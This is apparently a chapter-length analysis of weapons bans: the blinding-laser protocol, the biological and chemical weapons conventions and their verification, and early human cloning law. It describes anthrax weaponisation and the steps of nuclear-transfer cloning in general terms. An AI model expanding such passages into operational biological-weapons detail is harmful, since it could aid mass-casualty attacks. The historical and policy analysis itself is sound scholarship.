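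That spring the Chinese company Norinco exhibited the ZM-87 laser at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes as a major application. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck thinks these two products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer assume the weapons were decades away.

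In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. The report and the press coverage prompted the Pentagon to review its policy, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to William Perry, the secretary of defense, in support of a ban. On 31 August the Pentagon signed a $16.8 million contract for LCMS lasers. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and would support an international ban. Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that Perry's wording was meant to protect the LCMS. But on 5 October the Pentagon ordered the army to end the programme. The conference in Vienna adopted the protocol eight days later.

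### What the words cover

Article 1 of the United Nations text bans using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, or transferring them to anyone. The American delegates said this phrase included weapons that also had other functions, but the French delegate took it to mean weapons designed exclusively to blind. Under the French reading, a manufacturer could have avoided the ban by adding a second function. The Red Cross therefore urged the negotiators to write the American meaning into the text, and the article now applies whether blinding is a weapon's only combat function or one of several.

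Article 4 defines permanent blindness as incurable, seriously disabling loss of sight. It sets the threshold at vision worse than 20/200, meaning a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have counted fewer injuries. John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, advised against using either number because they measure blurring, as from a cataract, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. A few delegations insisted on a number so that they could establish whether someone had broken the rule, and one said its weapons designers needed one too.

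The test also measures both eyes together. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier looking through a rangefinder saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight in his left eye. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that the Red Cross described him as one of the first victims of a blinding laser weapon. But if his right eye still worked well, his injury would not meet the protocol's definition of blindness.

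The ban is also limited to weapons designed to blind "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The American delegation said this wording was meant to exclude systems used against optical equipment, such as gunsights.

An earlier draft would have banned using any laser to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might be charged with a war crime. Germany replied that the negotiators should worry about the victims instead. The compromise, Article 2, requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training their troops. Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate laser use.

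Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. An Austrian proposal for consultations over suspected violations also ran out of time. Austria wanted the rules to apply in peacetime too, but the conference agreed only that they should cover civil wars as well as wars between states.

### Which lasers are legal

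| Device | Purpose | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Rangefinder or target designator | Measuring distance or marking a target for other weapons | Legal, with precautions |
| Dazzler | Blinding someone temporarily | Legal if not designed to blind permanently |
| Laser aimed at electronic sensors | Disabling cameras or night sights | Legal, with precautions |
| Laser aimed at binoculars or gunsights | Stopping the person using them | Disputed |
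| Weapon built to blind the naked eye | Permanently injuring people | Illegal to use or transfer, but legal to make and keep |

The line between banned and permitted lasers depends on their purpose because their physical properties are a poor guide. A rangefinder that emits 10 millijoules in 14 nanoseconds reaches about 0.7 megawatts, compared with the 15 megawatts advertised for the ZM-87, but rangefinders can also blind. In one accident, the rangefinder on an American tank on manoeuvres in Germany injured both eyes of a 19-year-old civilian standing about 25 metres away. American military intelligence thought soldiers in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s might have used rangefinders to blind people on purpose. Article 1 would not cover this, because nobody designed the rangefinders to blind. A government that ordered it would still break its duty to take precautions.

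Dazzlers are harder to classify because the same beam can dazzle a distant person and permanently injure someone closer. Norinco claimed that the ZM-87 could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres and cause temporary blindness at ten. Human Rights Watch quoted two specialists, Bengt Anderberg and Myron Wolbarsht, who thought it almost impossible to dazzle someone in daylight without permanent damage. Britain sent a ship-mounted dazzler to the Falklands War in 1982 to make attacking pilots turn away, but later gave it up. An investigator deciding whether such a weapon is legal would need to know the distance at which its designers expected troops to use it.

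The LCMS falls into the disputed category. The US Army described it as a weapon against optical equipment, and army lawyers had concluded in 1994 that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not affect it. But if a soldier fired it at someone using binoculars, the binoculars would survive and concentrate the beam in that person's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is deliberate, so the exemption for incidental blindness cannot apply. That seems right, but the text leaves a government free to answer that it doesn't need the exemption, because Article 1 covers only weapons designed to blind unenhanced vision.

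High-energy lasers, which burn through equipment, are legal even though they can injure eyes. In February 2026, according to lawmakers, the American military used a laser to bring down a US border agency's drone by mistake (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*). That September, the navy's top officer ordered it to get high-energy lasers to sailors as soon as possible (Ceder, 2026, *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights*). The protocol has not stopped armed forces from developing the laser weapons they seem to want most.

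### Lasers aimed at crews

The protocol came into force in July 1998. It had 104 parties by 2015 and 109 at the United Nations' latest count. Watts's 2015 list of militarily significant states that had not joined included Egypt, Iran, North Korea, South Korea and Syria, but not China, Russia or the United States.

The United States cancelled the LCMS, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale. But in 2015 the *People's Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that China's military had been updating its "blinding laser weapons" (Fortune 2018). If the newspaper used the term in the protocol's sense, China kept weapons of the forbidden type, which would be a breach only if it used or transferred them.

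Several governments have since accused China of aiming lasers at their crews from ships or bases. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers in Djibouti had caused minor injuries to two American pilots, and China denied the accusation, according to SBS's *Australian helicopters targeted by lasers in South China Sea*. Seapower reported that in 2020 a sensor on an American patrol aircraft detected a laser beam invisible to the naked eye. The Australian Department of Defence (2022) said that a Chinese warship had shone a laser on one of its aircraft north of Australia. In February 2023 a Chinese coast guard ship aimed a laser at a Philippine patrol vessel, and the Philippine Coast Guard said the laser blinded the crew, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023).

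In July 2025 Germany summoned the Chinese ambassador after a warship aimed a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea, Euronews (2025) reported. In November, according to the Royal Navy (2025), the crew of the Russian research ship Yantar aimed lasers at British pilots tracking it. A widely shared story from November 2026 that a Chinese laser had blinded a Filipino soldier was false. VERA Files' *NO report of Chinese ship hitting BRP Sierra Madre personnel with laser* (2026) found no verified report of the attack, and the posts carried AI-content labels.

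None of the real incidents is a clear breach. The countries involved were not at war with each other, so the protocol probably did not apply. Even in wartime, the evidence would not show that anyone had used a forbidden weapon:

- **Djibouti, 2018.** The reported injuries were minor, and China denied responsibility.
- **The Pacific, 2020.** An invisible beam cannot dazzle anyone. The ship may have been measuring distance or testing the aircraft's sensors, but infrared light can also damage the retina.
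- **Australia, 2022.** The aircraft detected a laser, but the official statement mentioned no injuries.
- **The Philippines, 2023.** Temporary blindness would be consistent with a dazzler. Permanent blindness would be much stronger evidence of a breach, though investigators would still have to establish what the laser was designed to do.
- **The Red Sea, July 2025.** The Maritime Executive's *Before Houthi Attack, China's Navy Lasered a Surveillance Plane Off Yemen* infers that the beam probably dazzled the pilots temporarily, since the aircraft returned safely and later resumed its missions.
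- **The Yantar, November 2025.** The Royal Navy called the crew's behaviour reckless, but that does not tell us what kind of laser they used.

A government that let its crews aim powerful lasers at pilots from close range in a war could break Article 2 even if the lasers were legal.

### How much the weapon was worth

There is good evidence that armies had little use for blinding lasers. The United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons by some estimates, but had not fully fielded any. The LCMS cost at least $85,000 each, and the ZM-87 weighed nearly 73 pounds with its tripod. A soldier firing a laser could not easily tell whether it had hit anyone. Watts adds that a laser needs a clear line of sight and reaches few targets that an ordinary gun cannot. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said in 1995 that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding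 people.

Some of this testimony came from people who wanted to make it look as if the ban gave up little. Lodal was defending a policy the Pentagon had just adopted. Human Rights Watch was arguing that the lasers were illegal because the suffering they caused outweighed their military value, so it had a reason to rate that value low.

The purchasing plans suggest that the weapons had supporters. The United States had prototypes of at least five laser weapons, and its army planned to buy about 2,500 LCMS units in a programme worth $275 million. The Marine Corps ranked a similar laser fourteenth among 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat. Norinco presumably expected customers too.

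The strongest evidence that the United States gave something up is the cancellation of the LCMS, because its own lawyers had expected the weapon to survive a ban. But the LCMS had failed its first field tests because it was too heavy, and the army was due to review it again in early 1997 before starting full production. The army might have abandoned it even without a ban.

Public pressure clearly affected the timing. The American delegation opposed any protocol in January 1995 and supported one by September, and the weapon had not become noticeably less useful in between. But the pressure seems to have worked partly by making senior officials ask whether anyone needed the lasers. According to press reports, Perry found few senior officers willing to defend them. This suggests that a campaign can defeat a weapon with weak support, but we can't infer from it whether a campaign could defeat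 one that generals were determined to keep.

The United States also had reason to fear other countries' lasers. When the Pentagon announced the end of the LCMS, it said it hoped to stop the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon". American forces depended heavily on pilots and optical sights, and the Marine Corps warned that enemy lasers could stop its troops from looking towards the enemy. In 1990 medical experts estimated that lasers could damage the sight of 25% to 50% of soldiers who fought without eye protection. If that estimate was right, the lasers were useful weapons, but the United States had more to gain from a worldwide ban than from owning them.

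The United States probably gave up a weapon of modest value that some of its forces wanted. The records of the Pentagon's 1995 review could test this. If the army fought to keep the LCMS after seeing its test results, the United States gave up more than Lodal implied. If the army was already planning to cut the programme, the country gave up very little. Norinco's order book would show whether other armies wanted to buy the ZM-87.

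The states that stayed outside the protocol were not bound by its ban, so they offer another way to test whether low demand or stigma explains the restraint. South Korea is the most useful example, because it had the industry to build blinding lasers and a hostile neighbour that had not joined either. If its military considered the lasers and rejected them as ineffective, that would support the low-demand explanation, whereas stigma would be the better explanation if it wanted them but held back because other countries would condemn it.

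## Biological weapons: whether a ban can hold without inspections

Like the laser protocol, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. But this time one of the main signatories, the Soviet Union, badly wanted the weapon. It helped negotiate the treaty and then broke it by running the largest germ weapons programme in history.

### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

By 1969 the United States had been preparing for germ warfare for more than 25 years. It had made weapons from anthrax, tularaemia and several other diseases, and had stockpiled fungi that attack wheat and rice. On 25 November that year, President Richard Nixon gave up all these weapons and limited the programme to defence, although no other country had promised anything in return. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

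Part of the reason was that germs are hard to use as weapons. They take days to make anyone ill, sunlight kills many of them, and a change of wind can blow them back over the army that released them. The United States also had nuclear weapons, and according to the speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said the country would use them to answer a germ attack.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that germ weapons could become a cheap way to kill on a nuclear scale, and that American research was showing poorer countries how to build them. Because the United States already had nuclear weapons, he reasoned, it would be safer if nobody developed germ weapons.

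Meselson's argument depends on germ weapons working, and there was evidence that they did. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, American aircraft released live germs upwind of ships carrying caged monkeys. The results suggested that a single aircraft could infect people across thousands of square kilometres. The United States had more to fear from germ weapons than to gain from them, as Britain did with airships in 1907.

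Nixon also had political reasons. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve gas, and protesters were condemning the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. By renouncing biological weapons, Nixon could answer some of this criticism and still keep tear gas and herbicides. In public he presented the decision as an example to others, meant to "contribute to an atmosphere of peace and understanding" (quoted in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*).

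Even this voluntary ban had a small breach. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that a CIA official had ignored Nixon's order and kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin.

Britain had already proposed a treaty on germ weapons alone, with United Nations investigations of any alleged use. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this demand in 1971. The final text left out the investigations Britain had proposed. American officials did not insist on inspections, because the United States had already given up its germ weapons and would have to give up little more under an unverified treaty.

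### What Article I forbids

Members promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion. It forbids a material for all but peaceful purposes, so the treaty doesn't need a list of banned germs.

Suppose two factories each grow 500 litres of the same anthrax bacterium, in identical steel tanks and the same broth. One filters out the bacteria and uses a protein left in the liquid to make a vaccine. The other dries the bacteria's spores and mills them into particles small enough to lodge in the lungs. The second factory broke the treaty as soon as it started growing the bacteria for a weapon, but a visitor at that stage could not have seen any difference between the two factories.

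The words "types" and "quantities" let an investigator compare what a government holds with what peaceful work requires. Vaccine makers usually grow a weakened strain. They need a dangerous one only to test whether vaccinated animals survive, and a few grams are enough for that. A government with 500 litres of a dangerous strain would need to explain why it had so much.

| Activity | Position under Article I |
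|---|---|
| Growing a weakened anthrax strain to make a vaccine | Legal |
| Keeping a little of a dangerous strain to test the vaccine | Legal |
| Drying a few grams of spores to test gas masks | Legal if the amount fits the purpose, though rivals may doubt the purpose |
| Growing anthrax to fill bombs | Illegal from the start |
| Building a bomb designed to spread anthrax in war | Illegal, with no exemption for peaceful purposes |

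The last row comes from a separate clause on weapons and equipment "designed" for hostile use. In the late 1990s the CIA built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to study how it would spread its contents. Officials considered this legal because the purpose was defensive. Critics replied that the clause on weapons makes no exception for defence.

The criterion covers germs "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies even to organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. The laser protocol's wording is much narrower.

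But the criterion is hard to apply from outside. Some of the agents are microscopic, as Vaynman and Volpe point out, and even a government with large intelligence agencies can struggle to judge what they are for. In its annual arms control report, the U.S. State Department (2025) writes that it still has difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's public health research, drug production and defensive work from activities the treaty forbids.

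### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. Around the time it signed the Convention, its leaders decided to expand the programme and use the new science of genetic engineering. In 1973 and 1974 they set up Biopreparat, officially a maker of medicines and vaccines. It did make some, and these gave it a reason to own fermenters, freeze-dryers and laboratories for dangerous germs.

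Most of what is known about the programme's size comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. He said that about 60,000 people worked on Soviet germ weapons at the programme's peak, and that a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months in a war. Other scientists worked on plague and smallpox. Some experts think Alibek exaggerated particular achievements, but few dispute that the programme was far larger than any other.

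Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, it would have been hard to persuade them otherwise. In December 1991 Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation, saw that the old weapons plants had closed, and concluded that the United States had stopped. One visitor's change of mind is weak evidence about a whole government, but it suggests that inspections can reassure rivals as well as catch cheating.

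In the programme's worst known accident, on 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed hospital records. The United States suspected a leak and asked for an explanation in 1980, but could not prove one had occurred. Meselson, whom the CIA had consulted, found the meat story plausible for years.

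Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples showing that the victims had inhaled the spores rather than eaten them in contaminated meat. In 1992 Meselson led a team that interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Even in a city of more than a million people, it had taken 13 years and the collapse of the Soviet state to establish what happened.

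Foreign governments learned about the wider programme from defectors. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. Their hosts obstructed them, and the experts left more suspicious but without conclusive proof.

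Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had led the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. The State Department dates his public confirmation of the Soviet programme to 11 April 1992. Soon afterwards he told a newspaper that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits stalled within a few years because Russia would not open its military laboratories, which remain closed. Russia has also made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. The State Department concludes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the programme.

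### Iraq and the missing growth medium

Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so it was not a full member when it built its germ weapons. But signing still obliged it not to defeat the treaty's purpose. By the 1991 Gulf War it had made thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin and filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads, but it used none of them.

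After the war the United Nations Security Council sent inspectors with far greater powers than an ordinary treaty gives. They could go anywhere, take samples and demand records. Iraq told them it had done only defensive research, and for four years they could not disprove this.

The inspectors eventually made progress by looking at quantities. Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient broth in which laboratories grow bacteria, and about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but they needed perhaps 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the shipments would have lasted about 200 years, and the medium would have spoiled within several years.

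In July 1995, after the inspectors confronted it with these figures, Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons. It did not admit filling bombs and warheads until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month. Inspectors then supervised the demolition of the main factory, Al Hakam, which Iraq had said made animal feed.

Iraq shows that inspectors can find a hidden biological weapons programme, because the amounts of ordinary supplies can reveal it. But the inspectors there had four years and foreign suppliers' sales records, and they were working in a defeated country under sanctions. No government would give a treaty's inspectors as much access in peacetime.

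### Why the verification protocol collapsed

After the Gulf War, the Convention's members looked for a way to check compliance. In 1995 they began negotiating an additional treaty, called a protocol, and by 2001 the chairman had a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their biological defence work, their high-security laboratories and some of their larger production plants. A new organisation would have visited declared sites, some of them chosen at random, and investigated suspected breaches when a member asked it to.

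On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that further changes could not make it acceptable. The United States argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, who could hide weapons work in an undeclared building or clean a fermenter before the visitors arrived. The visits could also expose drug companies' secrets and show enemies where American defences were weak. In December the Bush administration tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

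The first objection has some support from history, since visitors to Biopreparat in 1991 knew what to look for and still came home without proof. Supporters of the protocol replied that it didn't have to catch every cheat. They argued that a false declaration would give investigators something to test, and that a country would find a large programme harder to run if it had to explain its growth medium every year.

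The second objection was more self-interested. American drug companies had opposed random visits throughout, and Russian tours of Pfizer plants in the 1990s seem to have hardened their views. The government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed the CIA's bomblet tests and a small germ factory that the Pentagon had built from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. These projects may have been legal, but inspectors would have asked about them.

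Other countries besides the United States had doubts about the protocol. Iran and several others wanted it to weaken controls on biological exports. Russia pushed for lists of germs and permitted amounts, which critics feared would imply a right to keep those amounts. Once the United States had taken the blame, other governments could leave these disputes unresolved.

### A similar ban with inspectors

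The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, uses much the same boundary. It bans poisonous chemicals and their ingredients unless a country intends them for permitted purposes and holds them in types and quantities that fit. A country may keep chlorine to treat water, for example, but not to fill bombs.

The chemical treaty also includes lists of chemicals, which inspectors use to decide where to look. The strictest list covers nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medicine and testing protective equipment. Factories that use other listed chemicals above set amounts must declare them and accept visits. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none has ever done so.

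| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Boundary | General purpose criterion | General purpose criterion, with lists to guide inspectors |
| Permanent staff | A support unit of a few people | About 500, at an organisation in The Hague |
| Routine inspections | None | Thousands |
| Stocks destroyed under supervision | None under the treaty itself | About 72,000 tonnes, all that members had declared |

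Eight countries declared stocks of chemical weapons. Russia had the most, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying them in September 2017. The United States had nearly 28,000 tonnes and finished in July 2023, more than a decade after its final deadline. Inspectors watched the weapons being destroyed and measured the quantities. No comparable record exists for the Soviet Union's anthrax, and other governments are still guessing what became of it.

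The inspectors have been much less successful with weapons that governments did not declare. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries shipped out and destroyed most of them. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint team from the United Nations and the treaty organisation held the Syrian government responsible. The treaty organisation's investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018.

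At the end of 2024 inspectors still had 19 unresolved questions about Syria's declaration, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December, and the new authorities let inspectors return. Investigators have also attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack in the Syrian town of Marea to a non-state group, Islamic State.

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that summer after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the same poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The treaty organisation's laboratories confirmed Britain's finding that the poison was a Novichok nerve agent. Months earlier, the organisation had certified that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had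 declared, so Russia had either kept some back or made more.

Novichoks were not on the treaty's lists in 2018, so no factory had to report making them, but they were still illegal as weapons because the general purpose criterion covers any poison. Members added several to the strictest list in 2019. The following year someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related chemical that was still not on it. A list can only include poisons that negotiators know about, so a careful violator can choose another. North Korea has not joined the treaty, and Malaysian police found that the killers of Kim Jong-nam, the North Korean leader's half-brother, had used the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017.

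The war in Ukraine involves much larger quantities. The treaty lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russian troops' use of tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, had become "standard practice", IDSA (2025) reports. The Kremlin had called earlier American accusations baseless. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022), which surveys an earlier State Department report, also lists Iran, Myanmar and Syria among the countries that Washington accused of failing to uphold the treaty.

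Inspections therefore worked well for removing weapons from governments that had decided to give them up, and fairly well for establishing afterwards what had happened in an attack. They did not stop Syria or Russia, but Syria's air force would probably have had much more sarin in 2017 if inspectors had not listed its stocks in 2013.

The chemical treaty may also have been easier to verify. A useful stock of nerve agent runs to many tonnes and needs unusual ingredients, while a germ programme can be restarted from a freezer full of vials. Inspectors would learn little even by counting every vial in a laboratory, because a small sample of germs can be grown into a large stock.

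### Another attempt at verification

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening it, with verification among its seven subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any government can block a decision. Richard Guthrie, who attends the meetings and reports on them daily, considered calling one report "arguing over phrasing while biothreats develop". In February 2026 countries still disagreed on whether every verification measure had to be legally binding, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

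Between the group's sessions, on 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump unexpectedly announced at the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this as a meaningful shift in rhetoric from a country that had resisted binding verification for decades, and noted that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant".

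Details were slow to follow. In a statement a month later, the United States (2025) promised "21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, presented the plan at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (United States, 2025), listed "what exactly is AI?" among the things the event would explain.

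DiNanno suggested in a speech that AI could help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. The Trench, whose author has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years, noted that the speech mentioned verification in its last paragraph without linking it to AI, and that the United States had submitted no working paper.

Some of these uses seem practical. Software that compared customs records with the needs of a country's hospitals might have flagged Iraq's imports of growth medium in 1988. But Iraq had an innocent explanation ready, and only people with the right to enter buildings and demand documents could show that it was false. AI could help inspectors choose which sites to visit, but they would still need permission to enter.

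The members' annual meeting opened and closed on the day of DiNanno's talk, without substantive debate. Russia had raised the same procedural objections as in the previous two years, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

The working group did better in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text of their final report. That figure overstates their progress, because the agreed passages lapse if the whole report fails, and the unagreed ones include some of the hardest. Iran and Russia had objected to the general direction of the draft in earlier sessions, while the United States questioned references to "legally binding" verification less than a year after Trump's speech. Delegates also disagreed about exports. According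 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, some states wanted easier access to biological materials, while others defended their right to refuse sales.

The draft would not create inspectors. According to The Trench, an earlier version proposed another working group to develop verification measures that might or might not be binding. The current group's last scheduled session is in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a conference of all members will consider the results in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

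### One large cheat and many countries without the weapon

The State Department's 2025 report accuses Russia of maintaining an offensive programme. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes a similar finding about North Korea. The State Department report also raises concerns about research in Iran and, according to The Washington Times (2025), about Chinese military work that uses AI.

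Outsiders can't check most claims about compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In a statement, Russia says it has always fully complied, and accuses Ukraine and the Pentagon of running a biological weapons programme. Russia took that accusation to the Security Council in 2022, in the only formal complaint any member has made under the Convention. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

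NTI describes satellite images of new construction at a Russian military site near Moscow that is consistent with a high-security laboratory. The commander there says the site is for defence. A country would need such a laboratory whether it was preparing vaccines against smallpox or preparing to use smallpox as a weapon.

American accusations have also been wrong before, most seriously about Iraq in 2003. According to Arms Control Today, a report covering 2002 and 2003 named six countries, including Cuba, as possessing or pursuing germ weapons. The list of outright accusations is now shorter, but the two reports used different wording, so the shorter list is weak evidence that fewer countries are interested in these weapons.

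In his reports, Guthrie describes the Convention as an underlying success because germ weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. He is clearly right about the limited spread. Even on the longest lists of suspects, well over 170 members have no known programme, and no government admits to having one. No army is known to have used germs on a battlefield since 1945.

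It is harder to say how much of this the treaty achieved. The United States gave up its biological weapons before the treaty existed, and Britain had given up its own in the 1950s. Many of the treaty's members had never planned to acquire any. Countries with nuclear weapons had a better deterrent, and most others had no enemy against whom biological weapons would be much use.

The ban has nonetheless hampered those who broke it. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme among medicine factories, and a weapon that nobody knows about can't deter an enemy. The stigma against biological weapons seems stronger than the stigma against landmines. Five European countries have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, yet none has left the Biological Weapons Convention, although the United States accuses Russia of keeping biological weapons too. Comoros and Kiribati joined the Convention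 in 2025, according to CBW Events (2025). Low demand for biological weapons could explain part of the difference, since mines are much more useful for defending a border.

The ban failed in the case that mattered most for the balance of power. The Soviet Union, which had the strongest interest in germ weapons, expanded its programme for nearly twenty years, and other governments learned its true size only because two of its scientists left. The ban probably had a modest effect on countries with a weaker interest, by making the weapons disreputable and denying those countries open help from abroad. That is a reasonable result for a treaty that requires very little of its members, but it would be a poor one if the Soviet Union had used its weapons, which the treaty did nothing to prevent.

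Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme sooner, but the Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused to sign a treaty that required them. In 1972 it was refusing foreign inspectors on its territory in arms talks of every kind. The alternative was probably no treaty at all. Without a treaty, the Soviet programme would have gone ahead much as it did, and countries such as Iraq could have bought their growth medium without claiming it was for hospitals.

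## Human cloning: whether law, disgust or weak demand kept it from happening

Governments never agreed on a treaty against human cloning like the one against biological weapons. They negotiated at the United Nations for more than three years but produced only a non-binding declaration. Yet thirty years after Dolly the sheep, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child, so the explanation must be something other than a treaty.

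### From body cell to embryo

Dolly, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Her makers used nuclear transfer, which is still the usual way to clone an animal. Dushyanthen (2026), in *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*, describes the steps:

1. A scientist takes an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell, and removes its nucleus, which contains nearly all the cell's DNA.
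2. The scientist takes an egg from another animal and removes the egg's nucleus too.
3. An electric pulse helps to join the body cell's nucleus to the emptied egg.
4. If the egg starts to divide, it becomes an embryo with almost the same DNA as the animal that supplied the body cell.

Within a week a human embryo is a hollow ball of one or two hundred cells. The outer cells will form most of the placenta and the inner ones the body. To produce a child, a doctor would place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. To obtain stem cells, which can grow into any tissue, a scientist would instead remove the inner cells, which destroys the embryo, and grow them in a dish. Supporters of this second use, often called research cloning, hoped to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would accept.

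The two procedures are identical for the first several days. Anyone drafting a ban therefore has to decide at which point it should apply.

### Method, result or act

A law against human cloning can forbid nuclear transfer, the creation of a genetically identical person, or the placing of a cloned embryo in a womb.

The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) defines cloning by its result. It forbids any attempt to create a person "genetically identical to another human being, whether living or dead", and allows no exceptions. Nineteen countries signed it on the first day, Laurance reported in *The Independent*. Britain did not, because it had not signed the wider biomedicine convention to which the protocol belongs.

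The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) says that only genes in the nucleus count when deciding whether a clone is genetically identical to another person. Otherwise a cloner could argue that the child was not identical, because a clone also gets a few genes from the egg's mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. German lawyers had already noticed this problem in Germany's 1990 law, which forbids making an embryo with the same genetic information as another person. The protocol also lets each country define "human being". The Netherlands declared that it interprets the term to mean someone who has been born, and under that interpretation the protocol does not ban research cloning.

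A legal boundary based on method can easily fail, as Britain found. Its 1990 law on embryos defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which nuclear transfer, the technique used in cloning, does not involve. In November 2001 a judge ruled that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the law. Less than three weeks later, Parliament passed a new law making it a crime to place in a woman any embryo created without fertilisation. Higher courts later overturned the ruling.

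The table compares a ban on nuclear transfer with the European protocol and Britain's 2001 law, which Parliament has since replaced with a stricter one.

| Activity | Ban on nuclear transfer | European protocol (result) | British law of 2001 (act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning to produce a child | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cloning to obtain stem cells | Forbidden | Depends on whether national law counts the embryo as a human being | Allowed |
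| Splitting an embryo to make twins | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Reprogramming a person's cells in a dish | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Making an egg from a skin cell, then fertilising it | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Growing an embryo model in a laboratory | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Placing an embryo model in a womb | Allowed | Forbidden if it is meant to copy an existing person | Forbidden if a court counts the model as an embryo |

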